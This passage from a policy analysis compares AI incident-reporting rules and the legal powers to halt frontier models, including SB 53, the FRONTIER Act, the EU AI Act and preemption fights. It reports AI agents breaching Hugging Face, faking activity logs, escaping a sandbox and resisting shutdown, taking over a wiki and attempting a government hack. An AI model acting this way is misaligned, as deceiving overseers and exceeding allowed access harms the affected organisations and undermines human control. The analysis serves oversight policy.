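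At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is clearly right for the three definitions that require harm, but less certain for the deception definition. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. A court could plausibly have found the incident reportable if it agreed that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The office told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every hacking incident at an AI company.

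Anthropic's text leads to the same result as California's, because nobody died or was injured. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report a loss of control. Under the EU code, it probably had to report a serious security breach by 25 July, five days after connecting the attack to its models. The European duty is less certain because the attack came mainly from an internal model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Such reports are confidential, so the public does not know whether OpenAI filed one.

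**When the clock starts.** The FRONTIER deadline runs from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The choice of date matters as much as the number of hours:

| Date on which OpenAI knew enough | Report due under a 72-hour rule | Report due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
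| 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July, when monitoring raised the alert | 22 July | 3 August |

The agents found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. If the reporting period had started on 5 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 8 July, but a 15-day rule would not have required one until 20 July, after the break-in. If the period had started in May, both deadlines would have fallen before the agents found the credentials. But the bill does not define "loss of control" or specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so OpenAI could have argued that one team's observation of odd behaviour did not mean the company had learned of an incident.

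Having to report early might have prevented the attack, because somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and decide whether it was serious. The report itself might not have helped, since the agency receiving it might not have understood it either.

### Three smaller incidents

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got online from an environment that was meant to have no internet access, and the automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) called it the second such escape in three months. Nobody was hurt, so neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's text would have required a report. OpenAI's proposal to notify victims would not have applied either, because the model only sent questions to an outside chatbot and did not break into it.

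The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report by 23 September, because a model that keeps running for two and a half hours after its operators try to stop it is out of control in any ordinary sense. There is no public record of a report to an agency.

In May, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and had kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web. OpenAI said it had treated the incident as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, rather than as a security incident. The Next Web concluded that the incident did not fit the EU code's categories cleanly. It might count as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but a lawyer could argue either side.

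The third case was a failed attack. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported that Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a simple hack on a Department of Education website. The department found no effect on its site. Of the rules in the table, only the FRONTIER Act might have required a report. OpenAI's proposal would not have required a warning, because it applies only after a model has gained access.

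Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that no transparency law passed so far in the United States would cover events like OpenAI's.

### Waiting for harm, or reporting near misses

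There are good reasons to limit reports to incidents that cause harm. Injuries are easier to define than loss of control, and trivial reports could easily overwhelm an agency with a small staff. Most of the agent activity that OpenAI had reviewed by late September was routine research on public web pages, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission. If every unexpected visit to a website counted as an incident, the serious cases would be hard to find.

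Harm is a very late warning sign when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose developers lose control of a model 50 times a year, and one such event in 1,000 seriously injures somebody. An agency that hears only about injuries would get one report every 20 years on average and learn almost nothing about which safeguards fail. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which is hard to do if the law excludes most of the evidence.

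Aviation once faced the same problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

NASA has run such a system since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report a near miss in confidence, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year. Separate rules require airlines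 to immediately notify accident investigators of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if everyone lands safely.

This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if the recipient does not punish them for it, but weaker evidence that anyone will act on the reports. The FAA had data on planes and helicopters coming close to each other near a Washington airport, but did not see the pattern before an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 such occasions in about three years, including 85 in which the aircraft had come very close.

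Near-miss reporting for AI would need analysts as well as a reporting form. Removing names from the reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are only about five frontier developers and each incident is fairly distinctive.

The US cyber-incident law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), shows how a reporting duty can be delayed for years. It gives organisations that run critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But Congress left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which organisations and attacks the law covers, and the duty could not start until the agency had done so. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 that would have covered about 316,000 organisations. It then missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and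 moved its target to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed.

CIRCIA does not cover near misses, since an attack must compromise a system to be reportable. A rule for five AI developers should be much easier to write than one for 316,000 organisations, although "loss of control" is much vaguer than a ransom payment. Congress could avoid some of the delay by putting concrete examples in the statute. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a reporting system and sets out its triggers in the statute, but without examples.

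CIRCIA also requires the organisation that suffers the attack to report it. That would have been only limited help in July, when Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Only the developer has the records that show what its agents were trying to do.

A broad reporting duty might encourage developers to look less hard for incidents. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to report a known incident, but a developer could avoid them by not detecting incidents. CIRCIA reduces the fear of reporting by barring regulators from basing an enforcement action solely on a company's report. A similar rule for AI should protect the report, but not excuse a developer that ignored the problem afterwards.

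Developers would also need a duty to monitor their models, which Lehane supports. Monitoring will probably get harder. Fortune reported that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. If an incident rule relies on developers reading that reasoning, they could miss more incidents as models improve.

The cases of 2026 suggest a reasonable compromise. A developer could have 72 hours to report when a model gets past another organisation's security, or when it escapes its test environment and staff cannot promptly stop it. This would cover the Hugging Face case and the September escape. The developer could report failed attacks and odd behaviour, such as the wiki posts, in a confidential monthly summary. Both kinds of report would be due whether or not anyone was hurt.

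### OpenAI's system for disclosing misalignment

OpenAI now publishes some of these cases voluntarily. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses them. OpenAI released it with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. That process addresses the failure in May, when one team's observation did not reach the right people.

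The framework covers misalignment that causes no measurable harm, which the state laws leave out. Researchers at other companies can learn from the reports, whereas a confidential report to an agency might never reach them. The framework's weakness is that OpenAI chooses what to publish. The company confirmed the wiki incident only after journalists had asked about it, and Transluce found the attempted hack of the Department of Education by examining data on the open web. Outsiders could find both incidents because the agents had left traces in public, but they could not have found one that stayed inside OpenAI's network.

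In August, OpenAI also asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require the written warning to victims. OpenAI had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A duty to notify affected organisations promptly is the most useful addition anyone has proposed, because a victim can change its passwords and repair the flaw, which a state emergency office cannot do. The rule should replace "prompt" with a specific deadline, and 24 hours from when the developer learns whose systems its model entered would be reasonable. OpenAI already notifies organisations voluntarily when its review finds a possible effect on their systems, so it could probably meet this duty easily.

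### What agencies have received

California has not published any information about the incident reports it has received. Its first anonymised summary is due in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

If the January summary lists no incidents, readers will not know whether developers had no reportable incidents or failed to report the ones they had. California could help by also publishing how many events companies asked about and which definition each event failed to meet, without naming the companies.

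New York and Illinois will start receiving reports in 2027. Reports under the EU code go to officials, not the public. In Washington, the SI Force told developers in October to report rogue behaviour, but it has not published a definition or a deadline. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its first public summary would not be due until January 2028.

Officials have therefore had to investigate after the fact. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web reported that 15 states had demanded that evidence be preserved. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

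METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the attack in August, but on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reported that they could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. So they could not determine what OpenAI should have done in May. AI has no equivalent of American air accident investigators, who can subpoena an airline's records and decide for themselves which period matters.

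### Whether a report can get a model withdrawn

The agencies that receive reports under the state laws have no power to order a model's withdrawal. California's office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but they would need authority from outside these laws to order one.

Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would look for violations in system cards, risk reports and outside evaluations, but not in incident reports. A company that failed to report an incident could face a fine. If it did report one, the agency could act only after a risk assessment or an evaluator had found that the company's models posed a significant risk, which could take months. This seems to be an oversight, since a real loss of control is better evidence of danger than most tests. Anthropic could fix it by letting a serious incident trigger an immediate outside evaluation.

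The FRONTIER Act would link incident reports more directly to government action. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report, and the Commerce Secretary could then issue an emergency order if the incident showed an imminent catastrophic risk. In Europe, the AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A report could prompt the Commission to use that power but would not automatically trigger it.

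So far, informal warnings have had more effect than incident reports. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a tip from Amazon about a jailbreak that no one has shown to have harmed anybody. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, but the research model mainly responsible was never on sale, so there was no product to withdraw. OpenAI quarantined the model's weights itself. Of the American rules and proposals compared here, only the FRONTIER Act would have let an official who received a report order the company to quarantine the weights.

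## Which government has the power to stop a model

No American state has a law for stopping a frontier model because of its risk, and the federal government has stopped one only by stretching export law. If lawmakers create a power for this purpose, they will also have to decide which level of government holds it. The European Union has already given the European Commission such a power, though the Commission would struggle to use it quickly.

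### Whether federal law should displace state law

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. If it doesn't, courts ask whether a company could obey both laws, whether the state law obstructs the federal one, and whether Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left no room for state law. A federal law can therefore set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar states from requiring more than it does.

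OpenAI wants states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard in practice, and then wants Congress to adopt much the same rules. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the federal rules would replace state rules on the same risks. Lehane says states should copy requirements for published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He would keep states out of national security decisions and highly technical reviews, which he thinks federal experts with classified access would handle better. States would still be free to experiment in areas such as child safety, electricity and AI education.

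This has the advantage that Congress would be adopting rules that companies already follow. But states can converge only if they stop experimenting. Audits are one of the three essentials listed by OpenAI's Lehane, and only Illinois requires them. If Illinois had copied California's law instead of departing from it, no state would.

Anthropic's June framework proposes that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law would displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour, and a company that complied with federal law could still lose a lawsuit under state law.

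The Trump administration has tried to curb state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A president cannot repeal a state law, so that December Trump issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An earlier draft, leaked and described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, criticized SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The draft also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that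 the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

The debate then returned to Congress, where the draft Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. That idea had already brought Trahan significant criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock notes that the draft covers state laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model, and defines development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets the safety thresholds for deployment. A state might still have regulated what happened after release, but it could not have enforced a release standard like the one in SB 1047, which matters more for a model that helps with biological weapons.

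Bullock would accept federal rules on disclosure, incidents and audits that replace state rules on the same subjects. But no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how broadly courts would read it.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, by contrast, leaves stronger state laws in force. A bill that did not mention preemption would often have a similar effect, because a company can usually obey a federal rule and a stricter state one at the same time. Keeping the state laws is safer while nobody knows how well a federal regime would work, but it makes the bill harder to pass, because ending state regulation is what many Republicans want most from a federal law.

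### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sending to congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court to stop a model and make a detailed case separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have had to consider the harm a stop would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from not stopping the model. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and Commerce could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts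 as a safe model.

The draft would also have displaced the three state frontier laws and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did think it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

This draft was too weak to meet Anthropic's own test for preempting state law. The strongest measures in the June framework include licensed evaluators and an agency that can restrict models without first winning a lawsuit. The draft had neither, but it would have taken more power from the states than the framework allowed.

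*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company had written its framework as a bill for a few offices that wanted to see it in that form. He promised to revise the section on preemption so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the company included the section because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law that does not constrain regulation.

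Cimino offered nuclear safety as a precedent for federal control, and it is a good one, but it supports narrower preemption than the draft's. The Atomic Energy Act reserves nuclear safety regulation for the federal government, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. A year later, the Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination.

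Cimino wanted courts to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can with dangers at work. American workplace law lets the Labor Secretary ask a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz objected that ordinary workplace hazards are a poor guide to mistakes that nobody can undo, and wanted the government to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards. A five-day order could do much of what Mowshowitz wants if the judge only had to find a serious danger, without first weighing the company's losses.

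On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the document's language on preemption was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would personally join its state and federal lobbying.

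Cimino and Amodei agree on where the draft came from and on its worst fault. But Cimino defended much of the rest as a reasonable basis for discussion, whereas Amodei treated having a finished text at all as a mistake. It is believable that a chief executive did not read a staff draft, but congressional offices would still reasonably have taken it as what Anthropic was prepared to accept. A promise to revise it means little until a revised version appears.

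### What a state can do that Washington cannot

A state can act when the federal government doesn't want to. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws while Congress passed none, and a state attorney general can sue a developer that the White House regards as an ally. States also control most of the law on negligence and dangerous products, under which victims would seek damages. A state's experience can also inform federal lawmakers, and Singer and colleagues hope California's will.

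The Constitution leaves states more room to regulate than companies sometimes suggest. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. But a state order to stop a model would work best if it came from California, where most leading developers are based. If Illinois alone banned the sale of a model, the company could block users in Illinois and sell it to everyone else.

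The federal government has classified intelligence, export controls and national reach that states lack, and it can negotiate with other countries. It is also much better at writing and enforcing technical rules. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company match its competitors, while the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such documents under the draft Great American AI Act. New York's financial services department can write some rules of its own, but Bullock doubts it could regulate Californian software companies as rigorously as Commerce could.

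The federal government is a better place than the states for the power to stop a model, but only if it is willing to use that power properly. State laws protect against a federal agency that neglects its job, and preemption would remove that protection before anyone knew whether the agency would do its job well.

**California's bills for 2027.** State legislators introduced two frontier bills in early December 2026. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, comes from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, comes from Senator Josh Becker and would regulate the pace of AI research directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two main limits, both due to start on 1 April 2027:

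- A cap on the share of its computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research and development. The bill does not yet specify the percentage.
- A waiting period after each change to a frontier model's weights, during which the developer may not use the model to automate its own research. The bill leaves the length blank too.

From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require developers to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction or for daily fines, with a maximum of at least $1 million per violation.

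This would give California far more power over what happens inside a developer than any state has now. But a company could still sell the model to customers during the waiting period. If the model was dangerous because it helped people make pathogens, SB 27's main limits would stop the company from using it in research but leave it available to the public.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they acknowledge its weaknesses. The two limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could use smaller models for its research. Training methods are improving so fast that a new small model may beat the older, larger models the waiting period would still allow. Independent checks on how companies divide their computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

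The April start is also optimistic, because California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. If Congress adopted preemption like that in the Great American AI Act draft, the preemption would almost certainly suspend SB 27's central limits, because they regulate how companies develop models.

### The European Commission's power to recall a model

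Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they do not need approval before release.

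The Act gives the Commission four powers, each more intrusive than the last:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model and its source code.
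3. It can tell the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern".
4. It can tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate".

The Act describes the last two as requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of $25 billion, 3% is $750 million. Illinois could fine the same company $1 million for a first violation.

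Before demanding a restriction, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this step in an emergency. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the judges suspend it.

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model in the four months since. Its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not to remove the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

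The Commission therefore has strong formal powers, but they are untested. Developers still make the first decision about whether to go ahead with a model. Those that sign the code of practice promise to do so only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria and make that judgement themselves.

Britain has much less legal power. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and cannot stop a release. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so.

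### A dangerous finding one week before release

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a finished model gives serious help with biological weapons, even with its safeguards on. The developer thinks the testers overestimated what a novice could do with the answers, and plans to release the model a week after the report. Assume that each law or proposal is fully in force and that the evaluator is free to warn officials. Today, an evaluator's freedom to do so depends largely on its contract, since the state whistleblower laws are written for employees.

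**In Illinois**, the release goes ahead. The finding is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. If the company conceals the disagreement in its public report, the attorney general might sue it for making a misleading statement. If the company reports the disagreement candidly and its own assessment satisfies its framework, it has probably complied with the Act.

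**Under current federal practice**, the result depends on who learns of the finding. The June review process measures hacking ability, so it was not designed to catch this model. CAISI could repeat the biological tests if the developer agreed, and advise a delay. The Commerce Secretary could send a letter like the one that took Fable offline within hours. Export law fits this case better than Fable's, because it expressly covers activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. But the letter would apply only to foreigners, so the developer might still launch the model for Americans.

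The developer could not reliably predict any of this. *Leviathan Waking*, a post on the policy blog Hyperdimensional, argued that the administration's written policy should have left Anthropic confident about releasing Fable without explicit approval.

**In the European Union**, the evaluator could alert the AI Office on Monday, and the Commission could ask the developer for its test results. Under the normal procedure, the developer would have ten working days to respond, which would end a week after the release. To act in time, the Commission would have to treat the case as an emergency and rely on another organisation's evaluation or a very hurried one of its own. It is also unsettled how far the Commission can act against a model not yet on the European market.

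Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would probably have finished its own evaluation by this point. Even if CAISI agreed with the outside evaluator, the developer could publicly explain why it disagreed and release the model on Monday as planned.

Anthropic's June framework would let the agency act on the evaluator's finding, but it refers to models that pose a significant risk "as deployed". Read literally, that wording would require the agency to wait until the model was released. Under the stronger version of the law described earlier, the agency could then order limits within days. It could block the launch only if the developer already had an uncorrected violation, such as a missing risk report. Amodei's November principles would let government act before release, but he has not specified the procedure.

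Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the Commerce Secretary could stop the launch. If the evaluator were the developer's licensed verifier and considered the danger imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary by Thursday. The Secretary could suspend the release on Friday, three days before launch, and the developer would get a hearing afterwards. If the evaluator were not a licensed verifier, nobody would have to refer the case, but the Secretary could still act on a tip.

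**Under the MONITOR Act**, the developer could not set a release date without federal approval. An official who took the finding seriously would not approve the model yet. If the official never decided, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, since American law lets courts compel agency action that is unreasonably delayed.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be inside the company and would have tested the model themselves. If their results supported the outside evaluator, the Commerce Secretary could block the release before Monday. If the results supported the developer, the outside evaluator's finding might have no effect.

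The table adds Anthropic's leaked draft and uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Who can stop the model | On what finding | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, under the Act | None; a broken framework or misleading statement brings a fine | Only after release | No stop to appeal; the developer can contest a fine in court |
| Current federal practice | Commerce Secretary, for foreign users | Risk of weapons or foreign military use, by Commerce's own judgement | Hours | No clear route |
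| EU AI Act | European Commission | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | More than two weeks, unless urgent | General Court |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Nobody outside the company | None; CAISI only advises | Never | No order to appeal |
| Anthropic's June framework, stronger version | The agency | Significant catastrophic risk from the model "as deployed" | Days after release | Expedited court review |
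| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce proves its own case and the judge weighs the harm of a stop | Depends on the court | Higher federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Days, before release | Department hearing, then the courts |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government, by withholding approval | The model does not meet the conditions for approval | No release until approval | Usual court review |
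| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or failure to meet government standards | Days, before release | Usual court review |

All three congressional bills could stop the model in time, but they handle the disagreement differently. Under MONITOR, the developer would have to persuade officials before it could sell anything. Under FRONTIER, officials would need evidence to order a stop, though the developer might not see it until the hearing. A new study of what novices can do with the model might take months, so neither side could run one in a week. The decision would depend mostly on how the official weighed a possible epidemic against a delayed product.

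A US order to stop a model would also reach further than an EU one. When Anthropic took Fable offline in June, Europeans lost access too, but an American developer could respond to a European ban by launching only in the United States. The ban would still protect Europe fairly well if the model ran on the company's servers, but not if the developer published the weights.
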